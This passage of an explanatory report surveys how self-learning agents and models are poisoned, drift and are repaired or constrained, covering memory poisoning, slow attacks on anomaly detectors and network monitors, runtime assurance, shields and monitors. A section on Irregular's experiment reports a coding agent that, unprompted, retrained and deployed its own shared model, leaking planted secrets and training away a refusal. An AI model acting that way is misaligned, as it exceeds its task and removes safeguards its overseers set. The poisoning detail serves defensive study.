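No single record in this sequence is false or malicious, so a filter that looks for harmful content would probably let all of them through. The company had allowed the agent to remember the refund, but not to make refund policy. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish permission to store information from permission to let it influence a later decision, which they call activation authority. For example, an agent may remember a customer's preference without being allowed to treat it as authorisation for a payment.

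They add that an update's success is no reason to give it more authority. The high rating showed that the refund had pleased one customer, but a selection process based only on ratings would have promoted the rule. They present this as a possible cause of drift and don't claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

Engineers can use the distinction to check whether an update changes the authority given to a piece of information. This is harder inside a language model, which processes facts, advice and instructions as one stream of text. The reminder that memories are "for reference only" was meant to limit their authority, but agents in the 40 cases still followed bad precedents about half the time. A limit outside the model, such as a payment tool that requires a customer's request and a manager's approval, wouldn't depend on how the model interprets its memories.

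### The agent that retrained itself

In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described a coding agent that changed its own language model while trying to repair an application. Irregular, a lab that tests the security of AI systems, used separate copies of the same freely downloadable model to power the agent and the application, which translated English into commands in an invented language called kelp. At the start, the application got none of the test commands right.

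According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, researchers told a coding agent that users were getting wrong answers to their kelp queries, asked it to make sure the application handled them, and gave it full access to the computer's command line. They didn't mention training, but the agent identified the application's model as the cause, trained it further and put the new version into service. Because the application and the agent used copies of the same stored weights, future instances of the agent would also run on the new version.

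Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the problem in the application's code. The more capable models suggested training even without any hint of it in the task or files. Agents were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

Irregular had set up a situation where training was an attractive solution. A model can't know an invented language in advance, and the agent had everything it needed to train a replacement and put it into service. The experiment shows that an agent can do this without being told to, but not how often it would happen in an ordinary company. Many companies use a language model through an outside provider's service, so their agents can't access the model's weights.

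The researchers then looked for side effects of the update. They had planted six made-up values in the training data. The new model, without access to the original files, could reproduce a password-like key for a software service, an email address and a home address, but not the other three. Information that only the coding agent could read had moved into a model that also answered the application's users, and deleting the original files wouldn't have removed it from the model.

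In another test, Irregular first trained the model to refuse questions about a list of fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions and needed fixing. The agent's own model had learned the same refusal, so asking it directly for answers about the competitors might not have worked. Instead, the agent wrote a short program that inserted the competitors' names into many training examples. Training on those examples removed the refusal.

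The agent was arguably doing what the complaint asked for, since the complaint didn't say which refusals the company wanted to keep. But the complaint was about a single application, and the update removed the refusal from every service and coding agent that used the model. Irregular points out that training a model and deploying it can each be a normal engineering task, but together they can produce a lasting change that nobody separately approved.

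## How can a bad update be kept out or undone?

Operators can keep out many bad updates by checking the incoming data and the retrained model before the agent uses them, and they can reverse others by restoring an earlier version. The checks work best against sudden or clumsy changes, and less well against false records that look ordinary or changes spread over many updates. Restoring the old model does not undo whatever the agent has already built with the bad one.

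### From arrival to release

Suppose twenty warehouse robots share a planning model that predicts a robot needs 1.4 metres to stop on a particular ramp. Overnight, robot 12 sends in 400 transition records in which it stopped within a metre. If the model learns from them, all twenty robots will start braking later. The ramp may have a new surface, robot 12 may have a faulty wheel sensor, or somebody may have falsified the records. The table shows how a cautious release process would handle these records.

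| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check the digital signature on the records | An outsider's forgeries, or changes made on the way | A faulty sensor, or false records that robot 12 signed |
| Hold the records in a separate buffer | A brief fault or a sudden flood of odd records | Anything that looks the same a day later |
| Compare them with an independent sensor, such as a ceiling camera | A faulty wheel sensor or a falsified log | A real but staged event, such as a rubber mat that somebody put on the ramp for one night |
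| Train a copy of the model | Training that fails or erases earlier skills | Harm that appears only when a planner uses the copy |
| Test the copy on fixed safety cases | Known hazards that the copy handles worse | Hazards missing from the cases, and backdoors |
| Release the copy to one robot, then to the fleet | Failures in everyday conditions | Rare failures, and attacks timed for later |
| Keep the old version | Nothing by itself, but it makes a return possible | Everything the agent derives from the new version |

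A digital signature shows which device sent a record and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. But an attacker who can write to the robot's logs, like the one in the SWAAP experiments, can alter a record before the robot signs it. The operator should also store each record's provenance, which covers where it came from and which models, notes or skills later used it. Provenance may reveal little when the record arrives, but it is very useful if the record later turns out to be false.

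Holding data back delays updates. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, suggest storing new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate a detector's false-alarm rate reliably. A day's delay may be acceptable for a network monitor, but it would be far too long for Ward and colleagues' ground robot, which had to adapt to simulated ice within seconds. Such a robot could quickly update a temporary model that it discards after each task, and run the slower checks on the data before using it to change the permanent model.

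Agents built on language models can hold back new memories in a similar way. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes several such systems. One, MemTX, blocks irreversible tool calls while the agent is relying on memories it hasn't yet accepted. Another, MemTxn, accepts an update only if its value appears in the evidence cited for it. This should stop an agent from saving an account number it made up, but it wouldn't stop the agent from saving one copied from a forged invoice.

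Tests on the retrained copy should include the planner, because a model can predict better and still lead to worse control, as Lambert and colleagues found. A small number of tests can miss a rare fault. If the copy would cause a collision on one descent in 1,000, simulating 300 ordinary descents gives only a 26% chance of seeing one. Letting one robot make 1,000 real descents raises the chance to 63%, but risks a real collision. Deliberately difficult test cases can find a fault sooner, but only if they include the conditions that trigger it.

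Experiments on spam filters show which attacks a general test would detect. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) found that adding 101 malicious messages to a training set of 10,000 could make a filter block so much legitimate mail that it became unusable. An operator who tried the retrained filter on ordinary mail would see this immediately. Nelson describes a defence based on this kind of testing, Reject On Negative Impact, which leaves out training messages that make the filter worse. He also studied attacks designed to block one particular message, which a general test could easily miss because they might barely affect the filter's overall score.

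### The hazard that looks like an error

Robust training limits the effect that a few bad records can have on a model. One method discards the most extreme records. Another uses the median, the middle value, instead of the average. Suppose the delivery robot has logged ten trips on route A, eight of 10 minutes and two that somebody has falsified to read 120. The average is 32 minutes. If the robot discards the two highest and two lowest times, the average falls to 10, which is also the median of all ten trips.

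Now suppose the two long trips took 40 minutes because route A really was blocked. The true average is 16 minutes, but the trimmed average and the median are still 10, so the robot would conclude that the route is never blocked.

The same conflict affects any filter that removes unusual data. Suppose a filter discards the most surprising 1% of 10,000 transitions, which is 100 of them. If 20 transitions record the robot skidding on ice, all 20 may be among those discarded, and the model will then learn nothing about ice. A false record that resembles ordinary driving would stay in. Hu and colleagues found that trimming made the damage from SWAAP worse.

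Quarantining an unusual record is usually better than deleting it. Another robot crossing the same ice that morning could confirm the hazard. But some hazards are too rare or dangerous for the operator to wait for a second example, so the operator may want different standards of evidence for different claims. It could immediately apply a report that the ramp needs a longer stopping distance, but hold the 400 records of a shorter distance until they are confirmed.

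This rule lets an attacker use a few false warnings to make the robots overcautious. It also requires the operator to know which error is safer. That is fairly clear for braking distances but less clear for network defence, where isolating a server on weak evidence may cut off people who urgently need it.

### How a slow attack stays below the limit

Engineers can also limit how far a single update may move the model. This prevents a sudden large change, but many small changes can still add up. Kloft and Laskov calculated how quickly this happens in a detector that protects a web server. The detector represents each request as a point and uses a running average of accepted requests, with a memory of n requests, as the centre of normal traffic. If a request lies farther than a radius r from the centre, the detector raises an alarm and doesn't learn from it.

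An accepted request can therefore move the centre by at most r/n, where r is the radius and n is the number of requests in memory, so i false requests in a row can move it by at most i/n radii. With a memory of 1,000 requests, each step is at most a thousandth of the radius. In tests with 20 classes of real exploit, the class farthest from normal traffic lay 0.179 radii outside the boundary. About 179 false requests in a row could move the boundary far enough to include it, with every step within the limit.

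A longer memory helps against some attacks. If the detector started with n requests and kept every later one, i false requests could move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Moving it by three radii would take at least 19,000 false requests instead of 3,000. But moving it by 0.179 radii would take 196 instead of 179. A long memory therefore gives little protection against an exploit that already looks nearly normal.

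Honest traffic gives better protection, because it pulls the centre back. If the centre has moved by D radii, each honest request returns it by D/n radii on average, while each false request pushes it away by up to 1/n. Let ν be the share of requests that are false. The pushes and pulls balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the average shift cannot exceed

D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 10% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.11 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. By this formula, the exploits in the study required an attacker to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack using the exploit that required the most, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

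The proof assumes that honest traffic stays centred where it started, which gives the detector a reference point that the attacker can't move. An agent in a changing world may have no such point, and a robot has none if an attacker can falsify everything it records on a particular ramp.

An operator can keep an early, tested version of the model and limit how far updates may move from it. For example, if the detector's centre may move by a thousandth of a radius per request, but never more than a tenth of a radius from the tested version, the slow attack can push it no further after 100 requests. Kloft and Laskov propose a related check based on false alarms, which rise as the centre moves away from honest traffic. If false alarms exceed a set rate, the system reloads a safe version and temporarily stops learning. The industrial detectors in *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) retrain on a mixture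 of old and new data, and the old data can also keep a model from drifting if they predate the attack.

Even without an attack, changes in normal traffic can use up the total limit. If traffic shifted by 0.02 radii a month, the detector would reach the limit and stop adapting after five months. The operator would then have to decide whether to make the current version the new reference. If an attacker had caused part of the shift, approving that version would give the attacker a new starting point.

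### Poisoning a network monitor week by week

Nelson tested slow attacks on a monitor that learns how traffic usually varies across a network's links. It is meant to detect denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a target with traffic. It retrains every week on the previous week's data, leaving out any periods it flagged as abnormal. The attacker adds junk traffic in advance so that a later flood looks normal.

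Without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67% of the floods. To raise this to 50% in a single week, the attacker had to add enough junk traffic to increase average traffic on the affected links by about 18%. When the attacker increased the average by 5% a week instead, the monitor missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 2% a week, it missed more than half after ten weeks.

The monitor's own filter did little to stop this. It rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic when that traffic grew by 5% a week or less. At 15% a week, the filter rejected much more at first, but its rejection rate fell to the same level within about a month. By then the monitor had been trained on so much junk traffic that it no longer classed it as abnormal.

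In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a monitor whose estimate of normal traffic depends less on extreme values. In Nelson's tests, it missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks of growth at 1% or 2% a week. With faster growth, the share it missed rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the monitor rejected more and more of the junk traffic. On clean data, it performed almost as well as the original.

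These multi-week tests used simulated traffic whose normal pattern never changed. Nelson also had six months of real traffic from Abilene, an American backbone network, but it varied so much that the original monitor often worked badly from one week to the next even without an attack. The tests therefore show only that robust training can separate growing junk traffic from a stable background. Separating junk traffic from legitimate growth is probably harder, since a monitor that rejects rapid growth may reject both.

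### Proofs against a limited number of false records

A certified bound is a proof that nobody can change a particular decision by altering up to m training records. Voting is one way to obtain such a proof. Suppose an operator divides the records into 50 groups by the time of recording and trains a separate model on each group, and 35 models predict that the robot will stop in time while 15 predict that it won't. An altered record affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Nine altered records would leave at least 26 votes against 24, so they can't change the majority.

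The proof holds even for neural networks, because it doesn't depend on what happens inside each model. But each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data and is likely to be less accurate. The method also becomes impractical as the number of altered records grows. SWAAP altered 500 of the 5,000 transitions in an update. Even if the models voted unanimously, withstanding that many would take at least 1,001 models, each trained on about five transitions.

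The bound also assumes that the rest of the data stay the same. In an agent that learns as it works, one false record can change the agent's next actions, and so the honest records it collects afterward. Those records may end up in every group. The proof covers a single update on a fixed set of records. Extending it to months of operation would require a limit on these later effects. If all 50 models started from the same pretrained network, they could also share a backdoor from it.

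### Why restoring the old model is not enough

Suppose the operator releases the ramp update on Monday and discovers on Friday that robot 12 had a faulty wheel sensor. Restoring Sunday's model may take only minutes. But if the 400 false records are still in the replay buffer, the next round of training could reintroduce the model's error.

The robots have also spent four days braking late, so their records from those days include skids and near misses that better braking would have prevented. The records are accurate and may be useful, but they come from behaviour the operator no longer wants. The operator also has to restore or retrain any stored policy that learned from the bad model. The scheduling software may have learned shorter delivery times from the same four days, and the operator couldn't find this out from the planning model's files.

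A full rollback also discards good learning. If 400 of the 50,000 transitions the fleet recorded that week were false, restoring Sunday's model loses what the fleet learned from the other 49,600. The operator could retrain Sunday's model without the false records, but only if they can be identified by their provenance.

Some models allow a more exact correction. The linear model that Liu, Fu and colleagues designed for a robot arm depends on two running sums, so an operator could subtract the false records from both sums and recalculate the coefficients. This doesn't work for a neural network trained by gradient steps. Each step starts from the previous step's parameters, so a false record also affects every later step, and subtracting the change it made at the time would leave those later effects in place.

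### What repair studies have measured

Research on self-improving agents has concentrated on blocking harmful information before it is stored or used. In their survey, Chen and colleagues explain that a repair is harder to demonstrate than an attack, because one success shows that an attack works, while a repair has to cover every place where the bad information might still influence the agent. They found little evidence on whether repairs reach items derived from the bad information, or whether they last once the agent starts learning again. They cite an attack called SkillJack, in which 80% of the attacks that worked through a saved skill continued to work after the poisoned records were deleted.

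*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents repair their own memories. In one example, a document tells an agent to use a temporary payment procedure until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the expiry date, and on 13 July it sends a supplier's payment to an obsolete account. A successful repair would remove the expired payment details and keep the supplier's valid preferences.

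The benchmark has 310 cases, which the researchers ran on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. Malicious content entered the memory and stayed there in 84.2% of cases. When the agents tried to repair these memories, they removed the malicious content 86.3% of the time but kept all the required harmless memories only 62.5% of the time. They did both in 56.1% of cases. Replacing the agent software's built-in memory with another system changed this rate by as much as 41 percentage points.

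These figures may overstate how well agents would repair a memory that had been in use for months. Each repair started from a copy of the memory saved just after the poisoning, before the agent had used the false entry in other work, so there were no later summaries or skills derived from it to find.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which deleting false memories did not correct an agent's answer. The agent had to identify a label on a web page, and its memory contained the same mistake as an observation, a statement derived from it and a short answer. One repair method deleted all three entries, but the agent repeated the wrong answer. Resetting the whole memory led to a different wrong answer because the agent lost useful context. The paper's own method deleted the three entries, kept the harmless ones and repeated the affected steps, which produced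 the right answer. The paper adapted this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often deletion fails.

False entries can be hard to find. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for agent memory, tested recovery methods on a memory store containing 30 planted false entries. A perfect score of 1 required removing every false entry, keeping the useful ones and preventing the false ones from returning. Doing nothing and erasing everything both scored 0. Detectors that search for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the entries were plausible false statements without the usual signs of an attack. Provenance records helped recovery most, but the same people designed both the format and the benchmark.

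*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses provenance to repair derived items as well. When a source proves wrong or out of date, the system first withdraws everything derived from it, such as summaries, stored answers and skills. It then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, and returns an item to use only after checking it. The system reduced exposure to invalid memories to zero, compared with 69.8% to 94.3% without this kind of repair. It also recovered 91% to 94% of the valid replacements that a complete rebuild would have produced, with 57% to 76% of the work.

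The reduction to zero depends on a complete record of what influenced what. If an agent writes a skill based on a false note and the log doesn't connect the two, the repair will leave the skill in use. An operator could log every note in the language model's context as a possible influence, since it is hard to tell which ones the model used. But if the agent had retrieved the false note in a fifth of its tasks, the repair would withdraw everything the agent derived in those tasks, most of which might be sound.

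These methods repair stored records and the items derived from them. If an agent has also trained its model on the false records, the operator would still have to restore an earlier copy of the model and retrain it without those records or anything derived from them.

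## Can an agent act safely while its model is wrong?

An agent can act safely with a wrong planning model if something outside the model limits what it may do. Engineers need such limits because screening won't stop every bad update. They can keep a simple controller ready to take over, or confine the agent to actions that would be safe even if the model were wrong by a stated amount. These methods guarantee safety only while their assumptions about the machine and its surroundings hold.

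### A backup that can still stop

Runtime assurance lets the learning controller act until a monitor calculates that its next action could make an accident unavoidable. A simpler backup controller, which engineers have checked in advance, then takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The switching rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) amounts to

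u = u_plan if F(x, u_plan) is in S, otherwise u_backup

Here x is the current state, u_plan is the action the learning controller proposes, F predicts the next state, and S is the set of safe states. For a car, S should contain only states from which the brakes can still prevent a collision.

The monitor's prediction can also be wrong, so it needs a margin. Suppose a car's learned model predicts that its brakes can slow it by b = 5 m/s² on the current road, and tests suggest that this figure is never wrong by more than e = 1 m/s². The brakes take effect t = 0.5 seconds after the monitor's decision, and until then the car keeps its speed v. If the road is clear for d metres, the backup must take over when

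vt + v²/(2(b − e)) = d

The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is its braking distance with the weakest brakes that the error bound allows. With 24 metres of clear road, the takeover speed is 12 m/s (43 km/h). As long as the error stays within the bound, the car will stop in time regardless of what its planner has learned.

Suppose wet leaves reduce the braking to 3 m/s², so the prediction is wrong by 2 m/s². The backup takes over at 12 m/s, as designed. The car covers 6 metres before the brakes act and then needs another 24 metres to stop, but only 18 remain. It hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. The monitor gives no warning, because its calculation uses the same false bound.

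| Error bound | Takeover speed with 24 m clear | Result if braking is really 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 13.2 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 8.3 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 12.0 m/s | Hits the obstacle at 6.0 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 10.6 m/s | Stops just in time |
| 3 m/s² | 8.8 m/s | Stops with 6.5 m to spare |

A wide bound slows the car on every dry road. More data may justify a narrower bound, so that learning lets the car drive faster but does not make it safer.

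An agent must also complete its mission, not just avoid collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier work on driving mainly checks local safety, such as whether the car will hit something or leave the road, and doesn't check whether the car can still complete its mission. A delivery car that brakes at every shadow it can't identify may never crash, but may run out of charge before it arrives.

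### Exploring where recovery is possible

Braking is a good backup for a car because a stationary car is usually safe. A balancing robot has no such backup, so it must stay in states from which it can regain its balance. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) showed how an agent can learn while staying within such a set of states.

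They use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that works like height in a bowl. If every step takes the agent lower, it stays in the bowl and eventually comes to rest at the bottom. To check this with an imperfect model, the agent needs a limit on the model's error:

|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ βσ(x, u)

Here f is the true next state after action u in state x, μ is the predicted one, σ is the model's uncertainty, and β sets the width of the margin. The proof assumes that this holds for all states and actions at once, with a high probability that the engineers choose. The method then works as follows:

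1. The agent starts with a policy that can already recover from small disturbances.
2. It divides the possible states into a grid. At each grid point, it calculates the greatest height the next state could have within the error margin. The point passes if this is lower than the present height by enough to cover the gaps in the grid.
3. The largest bowl in which every grid point passes becomes the verified region.
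4. Among the actions whose worst-case result stays in this region, the agent tries the one it is most uncertain about. If exploration takes it to the edge, it goes back to the recovery policy.
5. It updates the model and the policy, then recalculates the region, which can grow as the error margin narrows.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright. Its motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle, and the initial model used too low a mass and left out friction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the verified region had grown but still lay inside the region from which the pendulum could actually recover.

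The experiment didn't have the full guarantee, because the proof required a margin so wide that learning would have been slow. The researchers instead fixed β at 2, which made the margin likely to hold at any one state but less likely to hold at all of them together. The grid also becomes too large as the number of quantities grows. With 100 values for each quantity, a pendulum's angle and speed need 10,000 grid points, while the twelve quantities that describe a drone's motion would need 10²⁴.

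The analysis also assumes that the physics never changes. In the version with the strongest proof, the agent never widens a margin it has narrowed, so an action it has verified stays verified. If the pendulum's motor wore out, some of those actions would become dangerous, but the agent would still treat them as verified.

### Leaving room around the plan

Robust model-predictive control applies a bound on the model's error to a whole plan. The planner surrounds its intended path with a tube containing every position the agent could reach if the errors stayed within that bound. It accepts the path only if the whole tube is clear of obstacles. A second controller steers the agent back toward the intended path, so the tube doesn't keep widening.

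Suppose model errors can push a drone up to w = 0.1 metres off its path at each step, and steering reduces the existing deviation to a fraction k = 0.8 of its size. The deviation then can't exceed w/(1 − k), or 0.5 metres, so the drone can safely fly through a gap with 0.7 metres to spare on each side. If gusts push it by 0.2 metres per step, the deviation can reach 1 metre. A planner with the correct bound would look for another route, but a planner that still used w = 0.1 could fly the drone into the edge of the gap.

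Engineers therefore need a bound wide enough to keep the agent safe but narrow enough to let it move. According to *External Forces Resilient Safe Motion Planning for Quadrotor* (2021), earlier methods that assumed bounded disturbances could guarantee safety but were too inflexible to handle excessive ones, and one needed its bound changed by hand in sudden wind. *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) lets the drone learn from data it collects in flight, but its safety guarantee assumes a limit on the learned model's error.

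An error limit measured on training data may be too low. In *Dreaming Falcon* (2025), two learned models of a quadcopter performed well on their training data but not on new flights. Their predictions diverged from the true motion when the quadcopter changed from hovering to forward flight, even though one of the models had the basic equations of motion built in.

An agent can instead adjust the bound as it works. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) estimates the error of a neural network while all its layers are updated in flight. In simulation, the resulting tubes were narrow enough for a quadcopter to fly between obstacles in changing wind. Conformal prediction sets a margin that should cover a chosen share of errors, so some errors will still fall outside it. At 95% coverage and ten predictions a second, this would happen about once every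 two seconds on average.

The bound and the model should also respond differently to a gust. *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances* (2026) separates lasting effects, such as a payload or a steady wind, from brief ones, such as a sudden drop after a motor failure. The drone should learn only the lasting effects, but this is difficult because its sensors measure only the combined force.

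### Blocking actions that break a rule

A shield is a program that blocks actions that could break a formal rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent learns to save energy by choosing when to open the inlet valve, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. After each change, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out.

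Engineers write the rule in formal logic and add a simplified description of what the tank can do. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the description allows. It finds every state from which the agent can still keep the rule, and the shield allows only actions that lead to such states. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the maximum flow could raise the level from 94 litres to the forbidden 100.

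The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a bad action after the agent has chosen it. Either way, it works regardless of how the agent learns, and a bad update to the planning model can't weaken it. But the agent can come to depend on the shield. If a blocked action earns the reward of its safe replacement, the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues note that penalising the proposal doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids the action either, so an agent trained with this kind of shield needs the shield for as long as it operates.

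The guarantee covers only behaviour that the description allows. If a new pump delivered 3 litres a second, the shield would still let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

### Putting the limit inside the model

Shields are hard to build when the agent has only a camera, because engineers must connect the rule to the images. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, had the planning model learn about danger instead. They extended DreamerV3 to predict a cost as well as a reward, with a typical cost of 1 for each step in which the agent collides with something or breaks another rule. The agent then maximises

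R − λ(C − b)

R is the predicted total reward, C is the predicted total cost, b is the permitted cost, and λ is a weight that tends to rise when the cost exceeds b. One version also plans before each action. It simulates 500 sequences of 15 actions, keeps those whose predicted cost is below the limit, and refines the ones with the most reward. If too few sequences pass, it refines the ones with the lowest cost.

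On five simulated navigation tasks with camera images, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe-learning method with a planning model, but incurred 94.3% less cost. The table shows results from two driving tasks. In car racing, the cost counts steps in which a wheel skids.

| Simulated task | DreamerV3 reward | DreamerV3 cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
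| Car racing | 775 | 580 | 763 | 0.04 |
| Formula One track with barriers | 32.2 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 0.43 |

Acting safely barely reduced the reward in the first task but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. In a third driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests, but it still averaged 2.2 steps per trip with a collision or off the road.

These are good results for a learned limit, but they don't guarantee safety. As in the half-cheetah tests, the limit applies to average cost, so an agent could incur no cost on 99 trips and a cost of 200 on the next, and still meet a limit of 2. The planner also relies on the model's predictions of cost, which may be too low. Huang and colleagues set the limit, b, at 2 instead of 0 in the camera tasks because their cost model predicted a small cost even in safe states, and with a limit of 0 the planner might have rejected every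 plan. They also switched learning off for their main evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the agent would remain safe through further updates.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens, even when nobody has listed the possible hazards. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) keeps a trained DreamerV3 model running to make these predictions. At each step, the model predicts the next 16 observations. Once those observations arrive, the monitor calculates the average difference between them and the predictions.

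They tested it on a 600-gram quadcopter flying between the corners of a one-metre square. When they hit the drone with a broomstick, the prediction error rose to a clear peak, then returned to its earlier level after the drone had rebalanced. In a simulated version of the test, the error rose from below 0.25 to above 0.5.

The monitor detected the blow, but the drone recovered using only its ordinary policy. In another simulation, the researchers increased gravity by 50% for a walking figure. The error rose each time the figure fell, but it kept getting up and falling again. A monitor needs a backup action that suits the machine. An emergency stop may be enough for a robot arm, but a drone that stops its motors in the air will crash.

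The alarm may also come too late. If a car made ten predictions a second, checking 16 of them would take 1.6 seconds, and at 12 m/s the car would travel about 19 metres in that time. A monitor could check fewer predictions to respond sooner, but it would then be harder to tell a fault from noise.

Setting the threshold is hard even without time pressure. In a simulated task, the average prediction error was about 0.4 while a robot arm held a ball. When the researchers tripled the gear ratio of the arm's elbow, the error rose to about 1.0. But it had already reached 1.5 when the arm picked up the ball normally, so any threshold low enough to catch the fault would have raised a false alarm during the pickup. Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring individual measurements, since the elbow's rotation speed showed the fault much more clearly than the average did. They also caution that a prediction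 error doesn't show what caused it or whether the situation is dangerous.

### What an attacker can break

Some of these guarantees already cover an attacker who stays within their limits. The water tank's shield is designed for the worst possible flow, so it works whether the flow changes by chance or because somebody is controlling it. The tube in robust model-predictive control likewise covers any sequence of pushes within its bound. Statistical margins are weaker, because an attacker can choose the rare case that the margin leaves out. An attacker can also break the assumptions behind these guarantees.

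| Method | What it assumes | How an attacker could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup brakes | A true distance reading and braking of at least 4 m/s² | Falsify the distance or make the road slippery |
| Verified region | Honest measurements, bounded noise and fixed physics | Supply consistent false measurements |
| Robust model-predictive control | Disturbances within the bound | Push harder than the bound, or keep conditions calm until an adjustable bound narrows |
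| Shield | A correct description and a complete rule | Alter the equipment, or cause a harm that the rule doesn't mention |
| SafeDreamer | Accurate predictions of cost | Poison the model so that dangerous states seem harmless |

Consistent false measurements are particularly damaging to the verified region. In a standard Gaussian process with fixed settings, the margin depends on where and how often the agent has measured, but not on the values it recorded. False readings therefore narrow the margin as much as accurate ones do, and the agent becomes confident in a wrong prediction. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the agent can observe its full state and that measurement noise is bounded or similarly well behaved. An attacker who controls a sensor can make these assumptions false.

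A false state estimate can cause an accident even when the model is exactly right. Suppose the car's brakes deliver the predicted 5 m/s², but an attacker makes an obstacle 18 metres away appear to be 24 metres away. When the backup takes over at 12 m/s, it needs 20.4 metres to stop the car, so the car hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s. The same could happen without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose memory loses track of a hidden obstacle. Its planner selects a path that looks clear, and a delay then leaves too little time to stop.

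An attacker can also exploit the backup. A false obstacle will make the car brake when nothing is in front of it, and repeated false obstacles could keep it from ever reaching its destination. Widening the safety margins makes this easier, because less evidence then triggers the backup. Engineers can make both attacks harder by giving the monitor separate sensors from the learning controller's, although an object placed in the road would deceive both sets.

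### Networks have no stopping distance

These methods work best where physics limits how quickly a situation can get worse. A car can't jump 20 metres between two sensor readings, but an intruder with a stolen password can move from harmless access to full control in a single step. Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude such abrupt changes, because without continuity even a small policy change can produce very different behaviour. Some harm in a network is also permanent. Reinstalling an infected server doesn't retrieve data that the intruder has already copied.

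A safe backup action is hard to find, because isolating a server also cuts off its users. The defender usually can't tell which machines the intruder controls, and nobody can list every unsafe state in advance, since many depend on what a file contains or why a user wants it.

Rules still work where the harm is easy to count. A company could let a customer-service agent issue at most 50 refunds a day, each of up to £100, which limits the daily loss from refunds to £5,000 whatever the agent has learned. No comparable rule can stop the agent from giving a customer misleading advice, because a program can't reliably recognise misleading advice from the form of the message.

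Engineers can instead monitor for situations unlike those in training, called out-of-distribution situations. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built such a monitor for a defender of a simulated 13-machine network. They recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of two scripted attackers. One goes straight for the critical server, while the other takes over each part of the network before moving to the next. In operation, the monitor looks up the probability of each transition in these records and raises an alarm if it is at or below a threshold.

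With the threshold at zero, the monitor raised an alarm only for transitions it had never recorded. It did so in 1 of 1,000 episodes with the direct attacker and 15 of 1,000 with the other. Raising the threshold to 1 in 100,000 produced alarms in 782 and 1,000 episodes, respectively, so the researchers kept it at zero. The monitor could therefore detect new transitions but could not usefully flag rare ones.

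When the attacker switched from the slower strategy to the direct one during an episode, the monitor raised an alarm at the next step. The defender then restored the affected machine to a known safe state and changed to the policy it had learned for the direct attacker. After that, episodes had at most two unfamiliar transitions. When the defender changed policy without restoring the machine, it kept reaching unfamiliar states.

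In another test, the researchers removed everything the defender had learned about the direct attacker. The monitor still detected the switch promptly, but the alarms continued because its records didn't cover the states and transitions that this attacker produced. Samaddar and colleagues want such cases to go to human experts. That would help only if an expert could respond before the intruder reached the critical server.

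An event can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. If the company added a fourteenth machine, every state of the enlarged network would be missing from the records, even if nothing was wrong. Attacks can also look familiar, and an intruder who used only transitions that were common in training would raise no alarm. The researchers tested the monitor only in a simulator, with attack strategies recorded in advance, and they plan to add online learning so that it can adapt to new strategies. An attacker could then influence what the monitor treats as normal, as happened when Nelson's traffic monitor retrained each week on slowly increasing junk traffic.

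## Which systems have learned in operation, and what do the rules allow?

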